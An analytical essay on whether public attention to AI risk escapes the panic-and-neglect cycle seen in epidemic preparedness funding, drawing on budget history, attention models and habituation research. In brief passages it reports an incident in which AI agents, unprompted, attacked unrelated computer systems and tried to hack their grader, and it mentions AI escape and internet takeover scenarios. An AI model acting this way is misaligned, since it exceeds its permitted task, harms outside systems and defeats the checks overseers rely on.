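# Does AI escape the cycle of panic and neglect? Receding epidemics compared with continually advancing AI

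## How attention to epidemics rises and falls

Governments and the public tend to respond to epidemics in a cycle of panic and neglect. An outbreak brings a surge of attention and money, both fade once it ends, and most countries are again poorly prepared for the next disease. The cycle also comes up in arguments about artificial intelligence. People who fear that advanced AI could cause harm on a very large scale, through misuse or loss of human control, want public concern to last long enough to produce laws and institutions. Some of them expect that it will, because AI systems keep improving in plain view, whereas outbreaks end. Whether they are right depends partly on why attention to epidemics fades.

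### The steps of the cycle

Yong (2022), in *America Is Zooming Through the Pandemic Panic-Neglect Cycle*, an article for *The Atlantic*, traces the cycle of panic and neglect in the United States through HIV, anthrax, SARS, Ebola and Zika, under both Republican and Democratic administrations. When a new pathogen appears, few people outside the affected region notice at first. As cases rise, news coverage increases and politicians come under pressure to act. Regular health budgets cannot cover the response, so the government asks the legislature for emergency money and usually gets most of it. Then cases fall, because the response worked or because the disease spread less well than people feared. Reporters move on, and other causes that had to wait during the emergency compete for funding again. When the emergency money expires, hardly anyone is demanding its renewal. Trained staff look for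 other jobs and surveillance lapses.

The phrase was in use by 2017, when it appeared in the title of the International Working Group on Financing Preparedness' *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security*, a report by a panel that the World Bank had set up the year before. The World Bank's *After Ebola and Zika, Most Countries Still Not Prepared for a Pandemic* (2017) announced the report that May. By then, 37 countries had completed an outside assessment of their defences, but only two had turned the results into a plan with a cost estimate. The cost was low, at about $1 per person per year in the low- and middle-income countries that had calculated it. A comment in *The Lancet Global Health* the same month, *Financing of international collective action for epidemic and pandemic preparedness*, used nearly the same words for the pattern. Yong says he first wrote about it that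 year too. He returned to it in a February 2018 *Atlantic* article, which also ran as Government Executive's *The CDC Is About to Fall Off a Funding Cliff* (2018).

Funding for preparedness is hard to sustain. Peter Sands, who chaired the World Bank's panel, wrote in the preface to its report that "the mark of success is that nothing happens", and finance ministers always have current problems to spend money on. Jonas (2013), in *Pandemic Risk*, a World Bank background paper, adds that leaders have political reasons to neglect preparedness, because they think a pandemic will probably not happen during their term and that sounding the alarm will make them unpopular. Disaster specialists such as Jha call this NIMTOF, "not in my term of office".

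Memory also plays a part. Fox, a health-policy researcher writing in the first months of Covid-19, drew on an earlier account of a "fear-apathy cycle". That account rests on the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how likely something is by how easily they can recall examples. In early 2020, the examples that came to mind were SARS and MERS, two deadly coronaviruses that had never become pandemics. It was easy to forget how much work had gone into containing them.

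### Ebola money and its expiry date

American spending on the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 shows this mechanism. Health workers identified the first cases in March. At its worst the epidemic caused as many as a thousand new cases a week, and it killed more than 11,000 people in all. American agencies first spent about $770 million, mostly from their ordinary budgets. On 5 November President Obama asked Congress for $6.2 billion, and in December Congress appropriated $5.4 billion, according to *The U.S. Response to Ebola* by KFF, a health-policy research organisation. Congress classed the money as emergency spending, so it did not count against the legal caps on the rest of the budget. That helps explain the speed, since no other programme had to be cut. It also meant that the money was not part of the following year's regular budget.

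Most of the $5.4 billion went to fighting the epidemic itself. About $1 billion went to helping poorer countries detect and contain diseases early, and the share held by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public-health agency, was due to run out in September 2019. Meanwhile, Zika arrived, and the Congressional Research Service's *Zika Response Funding* describes a $1.1 billion package that the House approved in June 2016. The package was controversial, partly because it would have cancelled $750 million of other spending, most of it from health-insurance reform. Yong told Science Friday, a radio programme, that some of the Ebola money was spent on Zika. By January 2018 the CDC, with no promise of new funds, was preparing to scale back its work in 39 countries.

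Events had followed the usual cycle up to this point, but the CDC did not make the retreat from 49 countries to 10 that many politicians and newspapers later claimed. *False Claim About CDC's Global Anti-Pandemic Work* (FactCheck.org, 2020) corrected the error. Congress had moved the work into the regular budget, raising the CDC's base funding for global health protection from $58 million in fiscal year 2017 to about $108 million in each of the next two years and $183 million in 2020. Of the 2020 amount, $125 million was for global health security. The expiring Ebola money for the same purpose had come to nearly $600 million over five years, or about $120 million a year, so the regular budget had roughly replaced it. The replacement came late, after months in which staff could not know whether they would keep their jobs.

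### Covid-19 and the lost $30 billion

Covid-19 was a far larger shock and led to a far larger request. In March 2021 President Biden proposed spending $30 billion over four years on stockpiles, vaccines, treatments and training against future pandemics. By the summer, when more than 600,000 Americans had died, negotiators in Congress were considering as little as $5 billion, according to The Hill's *Democrats consider scaling back new funds to fight next pandemic*. In September the White House published a $65.3 billion preparedness plan and compared it to the Apollo moon missions, but asked Congress for only about $15 billion as a down payment, half of what Biden had proposed in March, as The American Prospect noted.

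The money was to come from the Build Back Better bill, a broad package of social spending. According to KFF's *Public Health Infrastructure and Pandemic Preparedness Provisions* (2021), the bill contained $15.8 billion for pandemic preparedness when the House introduced it on 27 September, and $3 billion in the version under debate on 10 November. One advocate quoted in The Hill's *Critics say Congress falling short on pandemic preparedness* feared that the White House plan would end as "a smart unfunded mandate". The House passed the bill later that month, but the Senate did not, so the remaining $3 billion was never approved.

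The American Rescue Plan, a $1.9 trillion relief law of March 2021, included $10 billion for preparedness, and the Biden administration set aside $7.4 billion from the law to recruit public-health workers. But this was again one-time money, and health departments were advertising jobs that might end within a year or two, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Promised Health Jobs Set to Vanish*. Yong had assumed that neglect takes years to set in and begins only after a crisis ends. In March 2022 he withdrew both assumptions because neglect had repeatedly set in within months, while people were still dying of COVID-19. He repeated the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm's comparison of American preparedness funding to Minnesota snow, which is deep in January and gone by July.

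The CDC's regular budget has held up better than the idea of a cycle of panic and neglect suggests. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the agency's core funding stayed between about $6.5 billion and $8 billion a year from 2011 to 2021, rose in 2022 and 2023, and has been roughly level since, with slight cuts in 2024 and 2026. These figures cover much more than pandemics, and they are not adjusted for inflation, so a level budget buys less each year.

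Abroad, the main product of Covid-19 is a treaty that governments have adopted but not finished. The World Health Organization (WHO) describes its Pandemic Agreement, adopted on 20 May 2025, as the first legally binding instrument of its kind. Countries cannot begin to ratify it until they settle an annex on sharing samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens in return for access to the vaccines and drugs developed from them. In September 2026, Health Policy Watch reported a warning about the delays from one of the agreement's architects (*Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). The French diplomat Anne-Claire Amprou joined the leadership of the talks in November (Cullinan, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, 2026). On 13 November, governments recommitted to having the text ready for May 2027, two years after the agreement's adoption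 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). A separate UN declaration on pandemic readiness looked likely in September to win the General Assembly's approval (Fletcher, *UN Declaration On Pandemic Readiness Appears Headed For General Assembly Approval*, 2026).

### Downs's issue-attention cycle

The rise and fall of attention to epidemics is one case of a more general pattern. In *Up and Down with Ecology*, Downs (1972) argued that American public attention to most domestic problems passes through five stages, largely regardless of whether the problem is getting better or worse.

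1. In the pre-problem stage a bad condition exists and some experts are already alarmed, but the public has not noticed. Conditions are often worse now than they will be once it does.
2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm follow, usually after some dramatic event. People are frightened and at the same time confident that a solution is near.
3. Then they realise the cost. A real solution would take a great deal of money and would require sacrifices from people who benefit from the present arrangement.
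4. Intense interest gradually declines. Some people are discouraged, some suppress an unpleasant thought, others are bored, and by this time another issue has usually reached the second stage.
5. In the post-problem stage the issue lives on in a sort of limbo, with occasional revivals.

Downs thought that only some problems go through this cycle. They tend to hurt a minority much more than the majority, to arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and not to stay exciting for long. The first condition fits poorly during a pandemic, because nearly everyone's life changes, but it fits well enough between pandemics.

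Attention to Ebola fell as cases fell, but in Downs's fourth stage attention falls while the problem is still largely unsolved, because people have learned what solving it would take or are tired of hearing about it. If he is right, people can also lose interest in a danger that stays visible.

Downs's fifth stage is also less bleak than "neglect". He thought that the agencies and programmes a society creates during the second stage almost always survive, and that an issue that has been through the cycle gets more attention and effort on average than one the public has never discovered. A later test, *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), found that the US government creates and reorganises agencies most when public concern is at its height or just afterwards. The months of alarm therefore matter, because much of what outlasts them starts then. The CDC's budget after Ebola and after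 Covid-19 fits Downs's account better than Yong's, in which the world "ends up where it started".

### The hazard stays when the signal goes

During an outbreak, people can easily confuse the underlying hazard with its signal. The hazard is the chance and size of a future disaster, whether or not anything is happening now. The signal is whatever people can notice of the hazard, such as case counts, news stories or a closed school. While a disease is spreading, both give reason for concern. When the outbreak ends, the signal drops to almost nothing, but the hazard of another outbreak remains.

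Jonas documented how attention to pandemic risk faded after the H5N1 bird flu scare, even though the risk remained. From 2005, governments and international bodies raised about $4 billion to help more than 100 developing countries control the virus and prepare for a human pandemic. Funding and political support began to drop sharply in 2008. A different flu strain caused a pandemic in 2009, but it was mild, and worry fell further. By 2013 international communication about pandemic risk had "nearly vanished", Jonas wrote, although H5N1 was still circulating in poultry in several countries and two more viruses with pandemic potential had just appeared in people.

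Jonas's arithmetic shows why the quiet between epidemics is misleading. Suppose a severe pandemic has a 1 percent chance of starting in any year, regardless of how many cases there were the year before. The chance of at least one in *n* years is then 1 − 0.99^*n*, or about 5 percent over five years and 55 percent over an eighty-year life (Jonas gives 51 percent). If a severe pandemic costs about $3 trillion, the expected loss is $30 billion every year, including years without a pandemic.

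Independence is a simplification, because people who have lived through one strain keep some immunity to it, and a vaccine technology developed in one emergency is available for the next. Other changes raise the hazard. Jonas warned that countries were letting the defences they had built against H5N1 decay. Yong, in an article that UNMC carried in 2022, pointed to climate change, which brings animal species into new contact and gives their viruses new hosts. Some infectious dangers, such as HIV and antimicrobial resistance, do not recede as epidemics do. But when an outbreak does end, people can still infer little about next year's odds from what they see.

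### Concern, salience and commitment

"Attention" can also mean concern, salience or commitment. Concern is the share of people who say, when asked, that something worries them. Salience is how high people rank an issue against others, either unprompted or when they have to choose priorities. Commitment is the money, staff, laws and institutions that continue without fresh attention. Many people may be concerned about an issue that hardly anyone would name first, and neither concern nor salience by itself provides funding or staff.

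The three diverged in the fight over the $30 billion. In the summer of 2021, a poll by the progressive group Data for Progress found that 71 percent of voters supported the spending. The group was also working with an organisation that lobbied for such money, and support for a budget item is only a rough measure of worry, but the spending plainly did not fail because of public hostility. It ran into trouble when it had to compete with paid leave and universal pre-kindergarten in the same bill. Between September and November, the whole bill shrank by half, from $3.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion. Its money for public-health infrastructure, which would have gone to existing health departments, clinics and staff training, fell by 55 percent, while its money for future pandemics fell by 81 percent. The cuts show how low a priority preparedness was for legislators, though not necessarily for the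 public, when it competed with other spending in the second year of a pandemic.

Commitment can also grow when public attention is low. The CDC's regular budget for global health security rose in 2018, well after the West African epidemic had left the news. It rose again for 2020, in a budget that Congress passed before the Covid-19 pandemic.

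## The argument that AI will hold attention because it keeps advancing

The signal of an epidemic fades when the epidemic ends. AI companies, by contrast, keep releasing more capable systems, and some people conclude that the public will keep finding fresh reasons to worry. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI capabilities keep improving.
2. The improvements produce events that people notice, such as a striking new model or an office that replaces its staff with software.
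3. Those events renew people's alarm about AI.
4. Renewed alarm sustains commitment: governments go on adding money, staff and laws, and do not let the existing ones lapse.

All four have to hold. If a system improves in a laboratory and nobody outside hears of it, the public has nothing to react to. If people are alarmed but legislators have other priorities, the money can run out much as it did after Ebola.

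The premise that AI's capabilities keep advancing is the least disputed part of the argument. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei described a smooth rise in AI's abilities over about a decade. Amodei runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, and so has a commercial interest in describing AI as powerful, but the main replies to the argument do not depend on disputing his account. He also noted that public opinion is less steady, with people deciding every few months either that progress has stalled or that some breakthrough will change everything. So even if AI advances steadily, some of the news about it will be reassuring.

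### An early version, and the lull that followed

*My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, published by Barnett in November 2023, is the fullest early statement of the argument. Barnett argued against what he called "the assumption of an inattentive humanity", the idea that society would pay little attention to dangerous AI as it arrived. In one story of this kind, by Marius Hobbhahn, an AI-designed virus kills about a thousand people and an AI tries to escape its data centre, but the public forgets such incidents as fast as it forgets an oil spill.

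Stefan Schubert objected to comparing AI incidents with oil spills, because people understand oil spills and don't normally expect one to be followed by a series of worse ones. AI is new, poorly understood and more powerful every year, so a harmful incident would also give people a reason to expect worse. This is probably the best reason to think that alarm about AI will follow a different course from alarm about other accidents.

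Barnett thought that the events of 2023 had proved Schubert right. President Biden signed an executive order on AI, Britain held a summit on AI safety, and many leading scientists signed a statement that mentioned extinction. All this happened while AI was still fairly harmless, and the timing suggested to Barnett that impressive language models had caused it more than any campaign had. He expected capabilities to rise "continuously and noticeably", and rules to become stricter as they did. He thought there was a 60 to 90 percent chance that, before 2035, the United States would adopt safety rules that included sensible tests for deception in the most powerful models. He was more worried that governments would regulate hastily and badly.

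Barnett was arguing against, among others, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about AI for many years. Yudkowsky had written in 2017 that there would be no "fire alarm" for human-level AI. When a fire alarm rings, people learn both that there may be a fire and that everyone else has heard the alarm, so nobody looks foolish by leaving. Yudkowsky thought that no event before the end would do this for AI. He could be right even if every new model frightens many people, as long as each of them thinks it would be embarrassing to say so.

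Events over the next two years counted against Barnett's forecast. In January 2026, Amodei said that worry about AI risk had peaked in 2023 and 2024, and that by 2025 and 2026 the opportunities of AI were driving many political decisions. He partly blamed sensational voices for provoking a backlash. He also said the technology had moved "considerably closer to real danger". Hundreds of millions of people could see AI systems improving throughout the period, yet political alarm fell. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that visible progress is enough to sustain alarm.

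Defenders of the argument can reply that the lull ended. In September 2026 Amodei called for slower development, and White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (2026) reports that other major developers backed him. But a lull of a year or two is long for a technology that changes this fast, and one recovery does not show which of the two patterns AI is following, because Downs's account of fading public interest also allows for occasional revivals.

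### Krueger's case that no disaster is needed

Krueger, a more recent advocate, does not rely on new models alone. He is an AI researcher at the University of Montreal and founded Evitable, a non-profit that educates the public about AI risk. In 2026 he published "Warning Shots: A Theory" in his newsletter, The Real AI. Many people who worry about AI assume that governments will do nothing until a "warning shot", meaning an event like Chernobyl or the attacks of 11 September 2001 but caused by AI. Some have told Krueger that they hope for one. He finds this grim and thinks it is mistaken.

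His first reason is his own observation that concern has been spreading and growing stronger for more than 15 years, and very quickly since the start of 2026. He adds that job losses could create the political will to stop AI even if no system ever escapes human control. He also thinks most people who ignore the danger would care about it if they paid attention or understood it better. If so, smaller events and deliberate efforts can both make a difference.

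One of his examples is a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how a swarm of AI agents, without being asked to, attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt. Another example is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement in which 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow AI research.

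The "theory" of the title is that people compare AI with the wrong things. Before most disasters, politicians could put off acting because their own lives were not clearly at risk, and some may even have preferred to wait until public anger forced them to act. A single AI incident could kill everyone, including the people in power, and a smaller one may not come first. If politicians understand this, Krueger argues, they will treat AI as they would treat a possible war with a rival power. He compares AI to nuclear weapons, whose destructive potential governments understood before anyone had detonated one, and to an alien invasion.

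This argument differs from the one with four premises, although the two support each other. The four-premise argument relies on continued advances in AI to renew alarm as it fades. But someone who has understood that a technology may kill them does not need a reminder every few months, any more than a person with a serious diagnosis does. If Krueger is right about politicians, their attention to AI would last even if progress slowed for a while.

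The argument's weak point is its "if" condition. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a mid-2026 post by the head of the French AI safety think tank CeSIA, tries to estimate how many politicians have understood the issue. It estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had one serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. In the US Congress, 40 members had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023, but only about three were pushing for safety at some personal sacrifice. The post argues for more spending on the kind of advocacy CeSIA does, an interest it openly admits, so its estimates are best read as an insider's impressions.

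According to the same post, the number of such members has been doubling roughly every five and a half months. That rate cannot have held for the whole period, because five members in early 2023 would have become more than 800 by mid-2026, and Congress has 535. Growth from five to 40 in that time means a doubling about every 14 months. The count is also a poor test of whether attention lasts, because it includes everyone who has ever raised the subject and so hardly falls when interest does.

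A reader who commented on Krueger's post objected to its view of how people form beliefs. The reader thought that most people's beliefs are largely emotional and change when something visceral happens, and that people find it hard to learn from history and harder still to learn from abstract predictions. The reader suggested that a vivid story, such as a detailed fictional scenario, a film or even a video game, might change people's beliefs without a real catastrophe.

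Krueger's evidence cannot settle this. Concern may have grown quickly in 2026 because people thought about the risk, or because they saw AI agents behaving in a frightening way. His nuclear comparison is also inconclusive. Governments saw the danger of nuclear weapons before any explosion, but they responded first by building them. A politician who realises that AI threatens his position may decide to slow it down, or he may decide that his country must have it first.

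### A simple model of renewed attention

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates why regular events could matter so much. Suppose that attention to any danger halves every six months unless something new happens. An outbreak draws 1 unit of attention and then ends. After two years, attention has halved four times, to (1/2)^4, or about 0.06 units.

Now suppose that AI produces a shock of the same size every three months. Over three months attention falls to √(1/2), or about 0.707, of what it was, and then the next shock adds 1. Just after each shock, attention is therefore

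1 + 0.707 + 0.707² + 0.707³ + …

with one term for every shock so far. The sum grows more and more slowly towards 1/(1 − 0.707), which is about 3.4.

| Time since the first shock | One outbreak | AI, just after the latest shock |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 months | 0.50 | 2.21 |
| 1 year | 0.25 | 2.81 |
| 2 years | 0.06 | 3.26 |
| Long run | 0 | 3.41 |

Attention drops to about 2.4 between shocks and then recovers. People forget each AI event exactly as fast as they forget the outbreak, and attention stays high only because the next event comes before they have finished forgetting. If the shocks stopped, attention would fall to about 0.2 in two years.

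A real pandemic would get far more attention than a new AI model. But even if the outbreak starts at 20 units of attention instead of 1, it falls to AI's long-run peak of 3.4 after about 15 months. That favours AI if steady attention produces laws and budgets. But if governments create new agencies for AI mainly around the peak of public concern, as the US government has for other issues, a level of 3.4 that lasts for years may achieve less than a few months at 20. Krueger seems to think of public anger in a similar way. In *On the political feasibility of stopping AI*, he argues that only a narrow range separates a society too calm to do anything substantial about AI from one so upset that getting rid of advanced AI chips looks moderate. On that view, alarm has to cross a threshold, and regular shocks help mainly by giving it more chances to do so.

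The model assumes that all the shocks are equal, that people notice every one, and that they read each one as a sign of danger. Each of the three main replies to the argument disputes a different one of these assumptions.

People may get used to AI advances. If they do, new AI systems will renew alarm less each time, or stop renewing it, and the shocks in the model will shrink.

An advance may also cause no alarm, either because the company keeps the system to itself and the public never hears of it, or because people hear of it only as a better product. If people saw only every second advance as a danger, shocks would come every six months, and the peak would fall from 3.4 to 2.

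Or perhaps attention does not last unless people can see harm. On this view, renewed alarm does not sustain commitment, because new AI models may frighten people, but without victims the fright may not last long enough to produce a law or protect a budget. In the model of attention, this means faster forgetting, and if attention halved every three months instead of six, the peak would again be 2. *Pandemic apathy*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes threats that people neglect because memories have faded from those they neglect because the threats have never yet materialised, and it puts superintelligent AI that does not share human goals in the second group. People could therefore neglect AI even if its continual advances kept it from being forgotten.

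In the model, missed events and faster forgetting lower attention but don't bring it to zero. If shocks come only every six months and attention halves every three, the peak is still about 1.3, compared with almost nothing for the outbreak after two years. Attention does fall to zero if the shocks keep shrinking towards nothing, so habituation, if it is true, is the most serious of the replies to the argument.

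### From alarm to laws

Even if the alarm does keep coming back, it still has to turn into commitment, and Covid-19 is discouraging on this point. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 analysis of which events might move governments, estimates that the pandemic caused 15 to 35 million extra deaths. Even so, societies have done surprisingly little about fairly cheap protections such as stockpiling protective equipment and monitoring wastewater. Covid-19 came in waves, and every wave filled the news again, but the renewed attention did not save Biden's $30 billion for preparedness. This makes it hard for an advocate of the renewal argument to dismiss the pandemic as a single shock that then faded.

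Alarm can also produce the wrong laws. In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht argues that once an AI issue ranks high with voters, its politics becomes volatile and detached from the merits of the policy. When people expect AI to take jobs, he argues, they will blame it for unemployment from any source. Politicians will attach AI to the causes they already have, and AI's fortunes will then depend on how voters feel about those causes. His example is a proposal from the left-wing politicians Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, which he considers so incoherent that even its supporters defend it only as political messaging. He therefore wants rules for the most powerful models, which need to be precise, to avoid public attention for as long as possible.

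Leicht does think that public pressure works well for blocking things, and that large-scale redistribution in response to job losses would be impossible without it. His advice about safety rules also depends on AI companies being willing to compromise in private. If they refuse, he says, the people who want regulation have every reason to go to the public. Still, his argument seriously weakens the premise that renewed alarm sustains commitment, since a law that passes in a panic and misses the danger is a commitment to the wrong thing. In an earlier essay, *Against Wake-Up Calls*, he compares such a law to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that German forces went around in 1940.

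People may also draw the opposite lesson from a frightening event. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of a terrorist who uses AI to create a devastating biological weapon. AI companies could respond that the real problem was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must now hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics. The alarm and the commitment would both be real, but the commitment would go towards developing AI faster.

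CeSIA searched 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI governance and found some evidence that concern focuses on nearer dangers. The term "cyber" appeared in 518, while 32 discussed biological risks, 15 mentioned superintelligence, and one mentioned a "takeover". A word search is crude, and an organisation may have good reasons for writing about cyberattacks. But a government that reads these submissions would see very little sign that anyone fears losing control of AI.

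Readers of Krueger's second post disagreed about whether public opinion can do much. One argued that disapproval rarely stops governments or companies when enough money and military advantage are at stake. Another, who had just visited congressional offices in Washington, thought this misunderstood the role of public opinion. This reader wrote that most politicians don't want to gamble on superintelligence either, but are afraid to say so alone. Public awareness makes them feel free to speak, and once enough of them have spoken, they all know that the others want to act. Public alarm would then work much like Yudkowsky's fire alarm, but only if people showed it openly.

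### A steady level may not be enough

Another objection applies even if attention and commitment both hold up. A steady effort makes sense for pandemics because, if the chance of a severe outbreak stays about the same from year to year, defences that are good enough this year will be roughly good enough next year, provided somebody maintains them. With AI, the progress that is supposed to keep people worried also increases what they have to protect themselves against, so maintaining this year's defences may not be enough next year.

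Spending on AI safety can fall far behind spending on AI capabilities even if nobody neglects safety. In a hypothetical case, safety spending grows by 30 percent a year, a generous rate for most public programmes, while capability spending grows by 80 percent. After three years, safety spending has more than doubled, but capability spending has grown almost sixfold. The ratio of safety to capability spending is then (1.30/1.80)³, or about 38 percent, of what it was at the start.

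*Pacing the Frontier* similarly warns that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that there is a real risk capabilities will then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as badly behaved as the one in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over much of the internet.

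The spending ratio somewhat overstates the problem, because safety spending does not have to grow as fast as capability spending if a method that researchers find once also works on later and larger models. A law may also cost very little compared with what it restrains. But methods that work on today's systems may fail on much more capable ones, and nobody can be sure in advance which ones will fail.

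Barnett would add that fear will grow along with capabilities, which in the model means larger and larger shocks. For attention to grow by 80 percent a year, each quarterly shock would have to be about 16 percent larger than the last. This could continue for a while, but worry reaches a limit once everyone is concerned about AI and voters rank it as their top priority. After that, protection can grow further only through institutions that do not need more attention each year to do more work.

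The other way to keep the gap from widening is to slow capabilities down, as Amodei now proposes. He wants companies to pace their progress so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now believes even an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Governments had not been ready to agree on such legislation in September, when White described policymakers around the world as stuck on how to balance safety and innovation.

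## The argument that people get used to AI advances

If each AI advance alarms people a little less than the one before, steady advances will not keep their attention. Habituation or a shifting baseline could have this effect. Habituation is a weakening reaction to a repeated stimulus, as when people who live near an airport stop looking up at the planes. A shifting baseline means that people compare the present with recent experience, so they may miss a gradual change. The same residents may not realise that the number of flights has doubled over twenty years.

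### When a reaction weakens and when it grows

Habituation is one of the simplest forms of learning and occurs in sea slugs as well as in people. A person who has habituated to a stimulus can still perceive it well but reacts to it less. The standard definition, which *Habituation to pain* takes from a 2009 paper by Rankin and colleagues, excludes weaker reactions caused by tired senses or muscles.

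According to *Learning in Plants*, habituation is faster when the stimulus is weak or frequent, and it carries over to similar stimuli. The reaction returns if the stimulus stops for long enough. A strong new stimulus can also bring it back, although this effect fades with repetition.

AI companies release new models often, and most releases are modest improvements, so people are likely to get used to them quickly. Someone who has stopped caring about new chatbots may also take little notice of an AI agent that can do far more damage. In the simple model of renewed attention, more frequent shocks always help sustain attention, but if people habituate, frequent shocks also weaken their reactions sooner.

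Repetition can also strengthen a reaction, an effect called sensitisation. In the 1970s Groves and Thompson proposed that habituation and sensitisation compete. According to *Habituation and sensitization in primary headaches*, their theory holds that any sensitisation prevails early in a series of stimuli and habituation prevails later. *Nonassociative learning as gated neural integrator and differentiator in stimulus-response pathways* says that a gentle touch typically produces habituation, whereas a forceful touch or an electric shock can produce sensitisation. *Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates* adds that strong stimuli may cause no significant habituation.

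For most people, a new AI model is closer to the gentle touch, while losing a job to one is closer to the shock. But these findings come largely from laboratory studies of simple reactions, and public opinion may change differently over years.

### How unusual weather becomes normal

Weather is a closer comparison, because whole populations experience it and the climate is changing gradually. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, measured how long unusual temperatures remain worth talking about. They used a list of weather words to find tweets about weather among 2.18 billion posted in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, they compared the temperature with the 1981–1990 average for that place and time of year. They then tested whether people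 tweeted less about an unusual temperature if their county had already had it for several years, adjusting for rain, humidity, cloud and the number of Twitter users.

Unusually cold weather in cold seasons prompted more tweets at first, but stopped doing so after about five years in a row. The reaction to unusual heat in hot, humid weather faded faster, though that estimate is less precise. People seemed to base their idea of normal on the weather of two to eight years earlier, especially two to four years earlier.

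People might have stopped commenting because they had adapted, for example by buying air conditioners. To check this, the researchers measured the mood of tweets that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made those tweets more negative even after five to ten years of exposure, so people had stopped commenting on temperatures that still made them feel worse.

A shifting baseline can hide a large change. If the temperature rises by 0.05°C a year and people compare it with the weather of four years earlier, the difference is always 0.2°C, which is easily lost in ordinary variation. This is still true after 80 years, when the total warming is 4°C. Moore and colleagues did a more careful version of this calculation using climate projections for a high-emissions future. Measured against their shifting baseline, 26 percent of years in this century would seem cooler than normal.

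The study has two limits that matter for AI. It measured how much people talked about the weather, and someone can worry about climate change without tweeting about a warm week. It also covered only ordinary temperatures, and Moore and colleagues thought people might find it harder to get used to storms, floods and wildfires.

### Lakes that no longer freeze

A gradual trend is easier to notice if it crosses a visible line. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu, Snell and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which more than 700 Americans read about a fictional town with cold winters and a tradition of skating on its lake. One randomly chosen group saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The other saw whether the lake had frozen in each of those winters. The researchers had matched the strength of the two trends.

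SciComm Bites' *Graphs that make the frog jump* reports that, on a scale of 1 to 10, the lake group rated the impact of climate change on the town at 7.5 on average, compared with 6.6 for the temperature group. With data from five real lakes, the ratings were 7.8 and 6.7. In a further experiment with about 400 people, 73 percent of the lake group saw a point at which the pattern changed, compared with 56 percent of the temperature group. Liu and colleagues call the sudden shifts people saw an "illusion" because the underlying change was gradual.

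The difference is moderate, at 0.4 standard deviations, in ratings that people gave just after seeing a graph. The researchers' paper, *Informing the Boiling Frog*, accepts that other causes could contribute, such as an emotional attachment to skating. It also leaves open whether noticing a change more clearly would make anyone act on it.

AI progress comes in both forms. A test score that rises by a few points with each model is like the temperature graph, while a task that no AI could do last year but some AI can do now is more like the lake. The renewal argument is therefore more plausible if the public mostly sees progress of the second kind.

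### Moving on to the next technology

Past alarms about technology also faded because something newer came along. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, names this pattern after Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to roll a boulder uphill forever. First, people worry about a new technology, usually because of its effect on children. Politicians gain by showing concern but leave scientists to find the answers. The scientists have little theory to carry over from earlier technologies, so they start almost from scratch. Before they produce much useful evidence, a newer technology attracts the public's attention and the cycle restarts.

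Radio is one of Orben's examples. Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million in 1940. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Similar fears followed about comic books, television, video games and social media. Orben argues that evidence settled none of these worries and that society "simply moves on".

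A survey of 1,500 American adults in December 2019 fits this account. Protzko and Schooler (2023), in *What I didn’t grow up with is dangerous*, gave people a list of 24 technologies and social changes and asked which ones were corrupting the young. About 73 percent chose social media and 5 percent chose radio. On average, people were 56 percent more likely to blame something they had not grown up with. This figure compares each person's own answers about different items, so it does not simply reflect older people's gloomier view of the young.

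Some people expected AI to follow the same course. The Center for Data Innovation's *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and Regulatory Caution* (2023) predicted that fear of AI systems that produce text and images would peak and then decline as people became familiar with the benefits. It advised governments to pause regulation aimed at such systems. More recently, *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* suggested that some current worries about AI could subside, as earlier fears about portable cameras did.

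But familiarity with AI goes out of date faster than familiarity with the radio did. A family that had owned a radio for ten years knew roughly what a radio could do, while a person who got used to the chatbots of 2023 knows much less about what an AI agent can do in 2026. The newer technology that draws people's worry away from one kind of AI may also be another kind of AI. People could then keep paying attention to AI in general without focusing on any particular danger long enough to write a good law. And if familiarity works mainly through childhood experience, as Protzko and Schooler's results suggest, it will take decades to calm the whole population.

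Fading alarm also doesn't prove that a fear was unfounded. Orben cites Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, who argued that by the time a technology's unwanted effects are clear, society has usually built so much around it that controlling it is slow and expensive. According to the University of Cambridge, Orben and other researchers have since pointed out that companies give generative AI to millions of people before completing basic safety tests.

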